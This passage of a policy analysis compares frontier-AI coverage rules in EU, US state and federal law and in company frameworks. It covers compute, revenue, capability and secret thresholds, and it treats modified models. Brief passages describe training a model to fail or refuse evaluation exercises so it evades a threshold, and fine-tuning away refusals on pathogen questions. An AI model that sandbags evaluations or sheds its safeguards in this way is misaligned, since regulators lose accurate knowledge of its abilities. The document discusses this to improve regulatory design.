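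| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Published framework; yearly outside audit of compliance with it; regular summaries of risks from internal use; registration and fees |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue over $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

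Developers in each higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below. The bill is harsher on small developers than the state laws are in one respect, because its daily fines apply to all frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan confirms that emergency orders could also apply to any of them. Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have added a revenue threshold for "frontier developers" themselves, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

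The House bill defines AI spending as money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. The money counts whether the company records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years, so choosing one treatment over the other doesn't lower the total. The definition doesn't include running a finished model for customers. A developer that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers would therefore have to divide the cost of the chips between the two uses, and the definition gives no method for dividing it.

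### A startup with investors but few customers

Suppose a startup has spent $2 billion on AI research and development over three years: $200 million in the first, $500 million in the second and $1.3 billion in the third. It has earned $10 million in total, has no affiliates, and has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

A startup with $2 billion in spending and $10 million in revenue is not a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. The bill requires both $1 billion in spending and $50 million in revenue for the large tier, so the startup does not need a framework or an audit. If meeting either condition were enough, it would need a framework and an audit.

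In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework with obligations for developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company's 2025 proposal had a similar structure but a revenue threshold of $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

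The startup's revenue is far below $500 million, but its third-year spending brings it under Anthropic's test. It would then face mandatory independent safety testing, and the government could block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk, according to Quartz (2026). The test covers the startup because a developer needs to meet only one of the revenue and spending thresholds, and because spending is counted one year at a time. If the startup had spread the same $2 billion evenly over the three years, it would have spent about $667 million a year and would not have been covered.

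| Rule | Does the startup face the stricter duties? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, by presumption | Compute above 10^25 |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No | Revenue below $500 million |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Yes | Training compute worth about $220 million |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Revenue below $50 million |
| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Yes | More than $1 billion spent in the third year |

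The revenue condition in the FRONTIER Act's large tier exempts well-funded developers that have not started selling much. It's hard to defend as protection for small firms, because the spending condition already excludes them, and a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford to write a framework. A well-funded developer with little revenue may have few users, which lowers some risks, but thieves can still steal its weights and its staff can still use a dangerous model internally.

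Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting the threshold his company was promoting. WIRED replied that a handful of startups arguably could, because a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

All the American laws described here first select developers by compute and then narrow the group by revenue or spending. A company with a dangerous model below 10^26 operations therefore stays outside these laws, however rich it is.

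*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes making the company itself the main trigger for regulation. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The clause has no compute threshold, and it would cover the startup above from the start of its third year if the startup had planned its budget by then.

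Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of what a compute threshold misses is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in 2024 that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. They think it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in the vetoed SB 1047. A rule based on spending would have applied to OpenAI regardless of this model's size.

The proposal also avoids some difficult questions that a compute threshold raises. Legislators who use a threshold have to decide whether running a model that keeps learning after release counts as training. They also have to decide what happens if a covered model helps invent a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a model below the threshold, since the new model might or might not be covered too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators could answer such questions, but they expect the answers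 to be complicated, to differ between states and to need frequent revision.

A company-based law also doesn't need to define a "new model". It could require a developer to disclose at regular intervals any major new abilities it has found in its models, and to report between those disclosures any decision likely to add substantially to those abilities. These duties would apply whether the developer called the change a release, an update or a new product.

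Some risks also come from combinations of models, which a model-by-model rule would not examine. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable autonomous model with no access to dangerous biological data, and a much weaker model that has some of it. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but together they could be. A company-based rule can require the developer to assess the two together and control who has access to both.

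Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law often regulates financial firms according to characteristics such as size, because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation goes product by product, because a maker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it ships. The comparison with banks works well for a model that a developer runs on its own servers, where a monitoring mistake can expose every user, but less well for a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer has little control over such a model after release, so most of the useful checks have to happen beforehand, as with a drug.

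The authors describe a mixed design, with a compute trigger and company-wide duties, as a possible intermediate step, and they don't want to abolish model-based rules. The state laws partly follow this design, since the frameworks they require must cover security and internal governance. But those frameworks only have to apply to the developer's frontier models, so a successor to o1-mini could still fall outside them.

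Lawfare describes a later version of the company-based approach, a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would belong to. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court.

### Developers that a money test can miss

A small laboratory with a dangerous model is the most serious problem for a company-based law. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that such a law may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread far behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for the remaining risks. If only a few smaller firms had such models, legislators could write another company-based rule for them. Otherwise, they mainly recommend making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack. They still think the largest developers need special rules because new risks are likely to appear at those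 companies first, which is a good argument for having a company-based rule but not for relying on it alone.

Spending thresholds also become outdated as measures of ability faster than compute thresholds do. If algorithms improve threefold a year and computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3, both within the estimates given earlier, the cost of training a model to a given ability falls by a factor of 3.9 a year. Training that costs $1 billion today would cost about $66 million in two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect their threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold because the leading companies change slowly. They are probably right if the aim is to follow those companies, but not if it is to cover everyone who can build a particular dangerous model.

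Foreign developers that publish their weights are also hard to regulate. The New York law covers frontier models deployed in the state and counts making a model available for copying as deployment, so on paper it can apply to a developer abroad. But a laboratory that gives its model away may earn too little to meet any revenue threshold. A similar laboratory owned by a large electronics company would exceed $500 million because its parent's sales count toward the total. American officials would also struggle to verify a foreign company's spending or collect a fine, and no penalty could recall weights people had already downloaded. These enforcement problems also apply to compute thresholds.

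A developer that spends $1.6 billion could also try to avoid coverage by splitting into two companies that spend $800 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already look through such arrangements, using tools such as the common-control tests in banking law, and that frontier developers are so few that an attempt would be obvious. The laws address this by counting affiliates, but the House bill has an apparent drafting error. California and New York include companies linked by control "directly or indirectly". The House definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", so read literally, it might not treat a parent and a subsidiary it owns directly as affiliates.

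Independent spin-offs are harder to cover. Researchers who leave to start a company take their knowledge with them, but the new company begins with no revenue or spending. An outside investor doesn't become an affiliate unless it gains control. Sales of finished models create another gap. The first version of the RAISE Act treated a buyer of the full rights to a frontier model as its large developer. The amended version and the House bill define a frontier developer by who trained the model, or started to, so buying a model would not by itself bring the buyer under either.

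A large university may take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, so California's revenue test could treat it as a large developer if it trained a frontier model. The statute has no exemption for universities. New York exempts the Empire AI research consortium, as well as accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research. The university exemption does not cover a university in another state whose model operates in New York. An exemption matters less at the FRONTIER Act's large tier, because few universities could spend $1 billion on AI in three years.

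Finally, with any fixed threshold, a small difference in revenue can greatly change a developer's duties. A California developer with $499 million in revenue has no duty to write a framework, while one with $501 million has the full set of large-developer duties, even though their models could pose the same risk. Since the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a developer that passes $500 million in February also stays in the lighter tier until the following January, a long delay for a fast-growing AI company.

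The FRONTIER Act's monthly calculation shortens this delay but doesn't remove it. If the startup began earning $5 million a month, it would take nine to eleven months to exceed $50 million, depending on how much of its earlier revenue had dropped out of the 36-month window. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, or longer if the act was less than a year old. Its model could be on sale for a year or more before the framework was due.

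## Coverage by capability tests and official designation

Compute, revenue and spending are indirect measures of what a model can do. A rule can also set a capability threshold (a level of measured ability at which stronger duties begin) or let an official designate particular models as covered. The EU AI Act and Executive Order 14409 both use both methods. The EU has published its criteria and procedure, while the American threshold is classified.

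### How the EU classifies a model

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute is only evidence of such capabilities. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has them unless the provider shows otherwise.

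The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can contest the classification at the same time. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*, a law firm's guide, says the provider can argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them but presents no systemic risk. A developer whose large training run went badly could use low benchmark scores as evidence for the first argument. Showing that a model as capable as the market leaders presents no systemic risk would be much harder, and Article 52 allows for this only "exceptionally". If the Commission rejects the arguments, the classification stands.

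The Commission can also designate a model that never passed 10^25 operations. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It can do so even if the provider never notified it, as the unofficial copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu confirms. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission has to consider:

- the number of parameters;
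- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, including special ones such as biological sequences;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses, which the annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
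- the number of registered end users.

Only some of the annex's criteria concern a model's capabilities. The last two measure how widely people use the model, because Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model for an equivalent impact as well as for equivalent capabilities. The annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria or set a pass mark, so a provider below the compute threshold can see what the Commission will consider but can't calculate whether its model will be designated. The Commission can also amend the criteria by delegated act (a legal instrument it adopts under powers the Act gives it), according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

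Suppose the hypothetical model described earlier, trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, turns out to be able to break into a company network by itself. Because it is below the 10^25 threshold, the law does not presume that it has high-impact capabilities, and the provider does not have to notify the Commission. The scientific panel hears of the result and alerts the Commission, which compares the model with the market leaders, considers its tools and users, and designates it. The provider now has the same duties as one whose model passed 10^25. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but the European Commission's *Article 52* page says the request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months to ask again.

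There is no confirmed case so far of a provider rebutting the presumption or the Commission designating a model. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection, so any claimed designation can be checked there. The procedure has had little time to produce cases. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office, which supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026.

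The technical work is also recent. The European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) reports that the Commission's research service worked with outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 on practical ways to tell when a model might pose systemic risk. Their work informed the guidelines on compute, but neither Article 51 nor Annex XIII specifies a test that a model must take.

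### The American classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days from 2 June 2026 to do two things. According to the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to develop a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models and determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, who could use it to:

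- ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help choose those partners, who get early access so that they can improve their own defences.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public gets it. News reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

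The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, to deciding on each model, or to both. Most readers think it covers decisions on individual models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) says the director is responsible for deciding which systems meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same person would then write the standard and apply it, with no outside check for errors. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

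Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn that its model is covered. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, argued in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the label isn't voluntary because the NSA applies it using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Although a developer can decline to hand over its model, it can't refuse the label. It would also have little basis for a court challenge, since the order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government.

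### What is known of the August framework

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July that the order leaves the agencies to define a covered frontier model. The 60 days ended on 1 August. A White House official confirmed that the framework was "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The administration then decided not to publish the framework.

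Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on a White House meeting of 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, the framework defines a covered model as one that:

- is closed-source, meaning that the developer keeps the weights to itself;
- has state-of-the-art capabilities;
- presents national security risks.

The sources found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Several officials, rather than one office, would review the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

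The definition was no clearer a month later. On 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies had not been allowed to scan or photograph the document and were working largely from memory. One source described the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

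The framework appears to depart from the order in two ways. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but bad at hacking would not meet it, whereas the framework's phrase "national security risks" could include both. The order also has no exception for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework excludes them and, according to Axios, states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

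| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability that counts | Capabilities matching the most advanced models | Advanced cyber capability; under the framework, reportedly state-of-the-art ability with national security risk |
| Compute filter | 10^25 operations | None known |
| Who decides | European Commission | Director of the NSA |
| Open-weight models | Included | Reportedly excluded |
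| How a developer can object | Arguments with the notification; reassessment after six months | No procedure in the order |
| Public record | List of models required | None required |
| Effect of coverage | Binding duties | Early access for the government, if the developer agrees |

### Decisions outside the American procedure

The two most important federal decisions about particular models in 2026 came before the framework existed. In the first, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's models in June. The models were shut down for nineteen days, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. The second decision concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two weeks after the export controls began, OpenAI announced that it was launching the model only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The administration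 cleared a broad launch around 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is an advocacy group opposed to the administration, and it infers OpenAI's motive. But OpenAI said it limited the launch because the government asked it to, and critics on the right describe the arrangement similarly. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime", according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

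It isn't clear how much the order's own threshold has mattered since. In late August the NSA's deputy director told a conference that the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One noted that his remarks did not show that the pre-release programme was fully running or that any company had submitted a model.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Developers have used capability thresholds for longer than governments have. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, High includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI must have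 adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

OpenAI used both levels in 2026. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards). In August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it classed Astra as Critical. Axios describes Astra as the first model to reach OpenAI's highest cyber threshold. OpenAI started releasing the model on 3 September but restricted its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

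Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups but had not reached CB-2. These findings are compatible, though the size of the gap between them depends on how Anthropic interprets its definition.

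These capability thresholds don't decide which developers a law covers, but they can still have legal force. California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining their thresholds, and to follow it. In practice, the law covers a developer based on compute and revenue, and the developer then applies stronger measures when its models reach the capability thresholds. The developer writes those thresholds, runs or commissions most of the tests, and interprets the results.

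Outsiders know more about OpenAI's decision than about any the government has made under its own threshold. OpenAI announced that it had rated Astra Critical, and its framework explains roughly what that means. Nobody has disclosed whether the NSA's director has designated the model.

### Why use capability at all

The argument for a capability trigger is that it covers models according to how dangerous they are. A model that can break into hospitals' networks is dangerous whether its training took 10^24 or 10^26 operations, and whether its developer is rich or poor. Distillation, better algorithms and extra computation when a model answers all weaken the link between training compute and ability, but a good test of the finished model would capture their effects. The developer of a large model that turned out mediocre would also avoid unnecessary duties.

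A fixed capability threshold also doesn't become outdated as training gets cheaper. If legislators set it at, for example, the ability to complete an intrusion into a defended network without human help, more models would pass it every year, and each would be as dangerous in that respect as the first. The EU's definition instead moves with the leading models. If interpreted literally, it could exclude a model it once covered because rivals had improved, even if the model was as capable as before.

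Unlike a single compute threshold, capability triggers also let rules match a developer's duties to the specific dangers its model poses. If a model is good at hacking but ordinary at biology, its developer could be required to protect the weights and screen users' cyber requests without having to prepare safeguards against pathogens.

A model's abilities are only part of its risk. The same model is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if forty vetted companies use it under supervision, so De Mooy would also have officials consider how a developer releases a model and how many people it reaches. By this reasoning, the exclusion of open-weight models from the August framework is hard to defend. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, noted that the framework leaves out the Chinese releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot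 AI that worry Washington most. For models already released abroad, the administration could fairly reply that those companies would never volunteer for a review by American intelligence and that no review can recall published weights. Neither reason applies to an American developer willing to submit an open-weight model before publishing it.

### Testing before anyone knows the duty applies

A capability trigger is circular if the duty it triggers is a duty to test, because the developer has to test the model to find out whether the law requires testing. This gives developers an incentive not to look for dangerous abilities, since a model doesn't become covered if its developer never finds any.

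Under the executive order, developers can volunteer to have a model assessed, but this works only for those that already suspect the model would be covered and are willing to have that confirmed. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal to take part as a possible gap in coverage. Secrecy makes this worse, because firms that did not attend the briefing may not take part for lack of information, as Semafor reported.

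A legislator could instead require every developer to test, which would remove the incentive to avoid testing but would be expensive. Assuming a serious set of tests costs $500,000 per model, testing the 324 models that Epoch AI had found above 10^23 operations would cost $162 million, while testing only the 33 above 10^25 would cost $16.5 million. Most of the extra $145.5 million would be spent on models that no one has reason to fear.

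Timing is also a problem, because a final test result requires a nearly finished model. This is presumably why officials asked for versions that were almost ready for release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model. A developer can predict this from its compute budget if the threshold is based on compute. For a capability threshold, it can extrapolate from smaller models or test early versions, but its prediction will sometimes be wrong.

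### Weak tests leave models out

A test can show that a model has an ability, but a low score might only mean that the tester did not try hard enough to bring it out. If coverage depends on the score, an undemanding test can leave a dangerous model outside the law. Whether current testing methods are good enough for legal use is a larger question.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a particular attack on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. A tester who allows 50 will record at least one success with probability

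1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

An attacker who can easily retry can make many attempts, so a threshold defined as "can complete the attack" means very little until the rule also specifies how many attempts count.

What a model can do also depends on its tools. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) found that a leading model could carry out a full attack on a real network by itself, and concluded that "evaluating models in isolation materially understates the risk". It recommends testing the model together with its harness (the software, tools and settings through which the tester runs it) and its degree of autonomy. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and gains from alarm on this subject, but few specialists would dispute the basic point. De Mooy goes further and asks for assessments of groups of interacting agents, because a score for one model does not measure what several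 can do when they share tools and memory.

Errors of this kind run mostly in one direction, so it matters who bears the burden of proof. In the EU, a provider whose model is above the 10^25 threshold has a reason to test it weakly, since low scores are the evidence for leaving the class. The Commission can reject the scores as unconvincing, in which case the model remains covered. Below the threshold the burden is reversed, and a model is left out if there is no good evidence for including it. OpenAI's response to the doubt about Astra in August was somewhat like the EU's approach above the threshold. When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, it tightened its controls without waiting for proof.

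A rule can copy this by requiring stronger evidence to remove a model from coverage than to add it. Some harmless models will then stay covered for longer, which is a modest drawback if coverage means further tests but a much larger one if it blocks their release.

### Secret thresholds

Developers can't plan for a secret threshold, and a developer that disagrees with a designation has no stated standard to argue from. The public can't tell whether officials apply the same test to every company. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. It has no evidence that this has happened, but secret criteria would make such favouritism hard to detect.

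Smaller companies lose the most from the secrecy around the framework. The large developers saw a draft and commented on it, but Nolan reported that open-weight developers were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the secrecy had also led to litigation by early September.

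Other sources of information have shrunk too. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that the government had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian body that tests frontier models, to stop publishing its findings. Those findings would have given developers at least a rough idea of what officials consider dangerous.

Secrecy has a purpose, because publishing the tests could reveal which attacks American agencies can carry out or worry about. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, says that an entirely secret process does not inspire confidence but argues that early knowledge of offensive and defensive cyber capabilities is worth keeping private. It also says there may not yet be much of a method to hide. If so, publishing it would do little harm to security, though it might embarrass the agencies.

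Published tests are also easier to game. A developer could train its model on the published exercises, which would raise its score without improving its general ability. The greater concern for coverage is that a developer could train its model to fail or refuse those exercises to stay below the threshold, while leaving the underlying skill in place. A user could still draw on that skill by giving the model different exercises or getting around the refusals.

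De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold but keeping the test secret. Export-control rules have long done this, publishing figures such as encryption key length or computer performance while keeping the government's assessment methods classified. For AI, officials could publish the categories of ability that count, the standard of evidence and the steps of the decision, but keep the test exercises secret. She would also give developers a written explanation, with narrow redactions for security, and an appeal to a different authority.

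The separation would resolve most of the complaints about fairness, but it would give AI developers less notice than encryption companies get. An encryption company knows its key length from the start because it chooses it, whereas an AI developer has to discover what its model can do, sometimes after release. The developer therefore won't know in advance whether it will be covered, even if the capability threshold is clearly worded.

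### A compute filter followed by capability tests

Many proposals therefore apply a compute threshold first and capability tests second. A developer whose model passes the compute threshold, which is easy to predict and measure, would have to notify the regulator and test the model. The developer would face more demanding duties, such as stronger security or limits on release, only if the tests found dangerous capabilities. De Mooy treats compute as "a screen, not a definition of risk", and suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests.

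Using a compute threshold to decide which models must be tested removes the circularity, because the developer knows a model's compute before testing it. It also reduces the notice problem, since the developer would know in advance that the model had to be tested, though not what the result would be. The threshold could be fairly low, because a harmless model above it would have to undergo some tests but would not be subject to the full set of duties.

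The weakness is that errors at the two stages multiply. If a share *f* of dangerous models passes the filter, and the tests detect a share *s* of those, the rule catches

*f* × *s*

of the total. With *f* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.8, it catches 72%. Lowering the compute threshold until every dangerous model passed it would raise this to 80%. Keeping the filter as it was and improving the tests until they detected 95% would raise it to about 86%. These shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why a lower compute threshold can't make up for poor tests.

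Safety rules need another way to cover dangerous models that fall below the filter. The EU can designate such models, and alerts from its scientific panel give officials a reason to examine them. Open-weight models are the easiest to check because a regulator can download and test them without the developer's help. A dangerous closed model from a small company is much harder to find unless researchers notice its abilities after release or someone uses it in an attack.

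No current regime has the complete sequence. The EU applies all its systemic-risk duties at the compute filter stage, and the American state laws have no second stage. The executive order has a capability test, but the test is voluntary and no known compute filter comes before it.

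## Modified models, internal use and changes to the thresholds

A model can enter or leave the scope of a law after its developer first trains it. Developers keep training their models, use them internally before release and sometimes publish the weights. Customers train their own versions. Officials and legislators can also change the thresholds.

### One model from training to release

A hypothetical developer trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 operations. The developer earns $1 billion a year and has spent $3 billion on AI over three years. These amounts are enough to make it a large developer under California law and the FRONTIER Act, but only once it has a frontier model.

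| Stage | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts | Developer notifies the Commission; risk assessment begins | No duties | No duties |
| Staff use the model internally | Risk assessment continues | No duties | No duties |
| Customers get access | Documentation and a public summary of training data | No duties | No duties |
| Developer adds 8 × 10^25 operations of training | Same model; documents need updating | Becomes a frontier model | Becomes a frontier model |
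| A customer fine-tunes a copy of the first version | Customer becomes a provider if it adds more than 10^25 | No duties | No duties |
| Developer publishes the new version's weights | Duties continue; no open-source exemption | New report if the developer considers this a substantial modification | New report |

The EU duties begin first because the European Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run. A provider of a systemic-risk model has to assess and reduce risks throughout that lifecycle, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. These duties continue while a provider disputes the classification. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but they can apply again. A provider that avoided the classification because its model scored badly must notify the Commission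 again if further training substantially changes those scores.

At 3 × 10^25 operations, the model is still below the American threshold. If the developer had planned a run of 2 × 10^26, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would probably have covered the developer from the first day of training, because its definition of a frontier developer includes one that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. The wording is awkward because a model only becomes a frontier model after its training has used more than 10^26 operations, but the phrase would have little purpose if it excluded developers that intend to pass the threshold. Once the registration rules apply, a large developer would also need to register with the Commerce Department before developing such a model.

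### Further training and "substantial modification"

A year after release, the developer trains the model further with reinforcement learning, using 8 × 10^25 operations and bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Under the EU guidelines this is still the same model, so the developer updates its documents and continues its risk assessment. In the United States, SB 53 and the House bill both add later training to the original run, so the model is now a frontier model. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the new version.

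A model's compute total can't fall, so a frontier model remains one unless the law changes. Its developer can still have fewer duties if the developer's revenue or spending drops below the minimum for its tier.

After the first transparency report, the developer must publish another each time it releases a version with a "substantial modification". The House bill defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a feature. A developer that gave a chatbot control of a web browser might have to publish a new report even if the weights had not changed.

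All the examples concern deployment, which may leave a gap. If another round of training made a model much better at finding software vulnerabilities, and the developer offered it to the same customers through the same interface, the definition, read literally, might not cover the change. The developer would have to report it only if the retrained model counted as "new", a word the bill doesn't define. The bill also uses "substantial modification" when it lists the kinds of later training that count towards 10^26, and a change in deployment makes little sense there. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, would have 180 days after enactment to write more detailed criteria and could resolve both problems.

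California's SB 53 requires a report for a substantially modified frontier model but largely leaves developers to decide which modifications are substantial. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides. The law firm Nelson Mullins sensibly advises companies to write an internal definition that covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes. Even with such definitions, two companies could make the same change and reach different conclusions about whether to report it.

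The House bill's similar term "material modification" refers to a change in the developer's safety framework. A large developer that significantly changed how it assessed risk would have 30 days to publish a justification, even if it had not modified any model.

### Fine-tuning by another company

Now suppose that a customer licensed a copy of the first version, the one with 3 × 10^25 operations, and wants to train it further. The EU Act doesn't specify when such a customer becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission reserves this for modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For this model, the threshold is

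(3 × 10^25) / 3 = 10^25

A customer modifying a model with 400 billion parameters would pass this threshold by training it on about 4.2 trillion more tokens, which would cost around $11 million at the rental prices assumed earlier. The customer would then have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The customer's documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary would have to cover only the modification.

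If the customer doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A customer that trains our model with 5 × 10^24 operations would exceed this substitute but not the threshold based on the original compute, so it has a good reason to ask for the original figure.

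The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would be easier to reach when modifying a large model than a small one. The Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such an extensive modification will change the model's systemic risk. It acknowledges that few modifications currently pass the threshold and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

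A modification may greatly change a model's risk while using far less compute than the threshold. A customer who fine-tuned our model on a billion tokens to stop it refusing questions about pathogens would use 2.4 × 10^21 operations, about 4,000 times less than the threshold. The Commission could still argue that this significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the threshold is only indicative. But a company reading the guidelines would reasonably conclude that it was not a provider.

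The fraction can also leave nobody clearly responsible for a model that passes 10^25. Suppose training the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the company added less than a third, so by this test it isn't the provider. The original developer didn't do the extra training, and its own model is still below the threshold.

Customers often fine-tune a model through the developer's own service without receiving the weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may help determine who made the modification, so the developer might remain responsible in such cases.

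Neither SB 53 nor the U.S. House of Representatives bill has an equivalent fraction. The House text counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a small firm that downloads the 1.1 × 10^26 version and briefly fine-tunes it has trained a frontier model and must file transparency and incident reports. On the other reading, only the firm's own compute counts, so a company could add 9 × 10^25 operations to someone else's frontier model without taking on any duties. A rule based on the share of compute added, or on the change in the model's abilities, would work better than either reading.

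### Publishing the weights

When the developer of our model publishes the new version's weights, the House bill requires another transparency report, because releasing weights is one of its examples of a substantial modification. Requiring a new report makes sense even though the model is unchanged, because anyone can now remove its safeguards.

In the EU, providers that release a smaller general-purpose model free of charge under a free and open-source licence don't have to write technical documentation for it. This exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models. The guidelines define a model's lifecycle to include its use as well as its development and availability, so the duties for published weights have no obvious end. People may keep running copies long after the developer has stopped working on the model, but the developer can do little about those copies beyond issuing warnings and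 updates.

### Models used only inside the company

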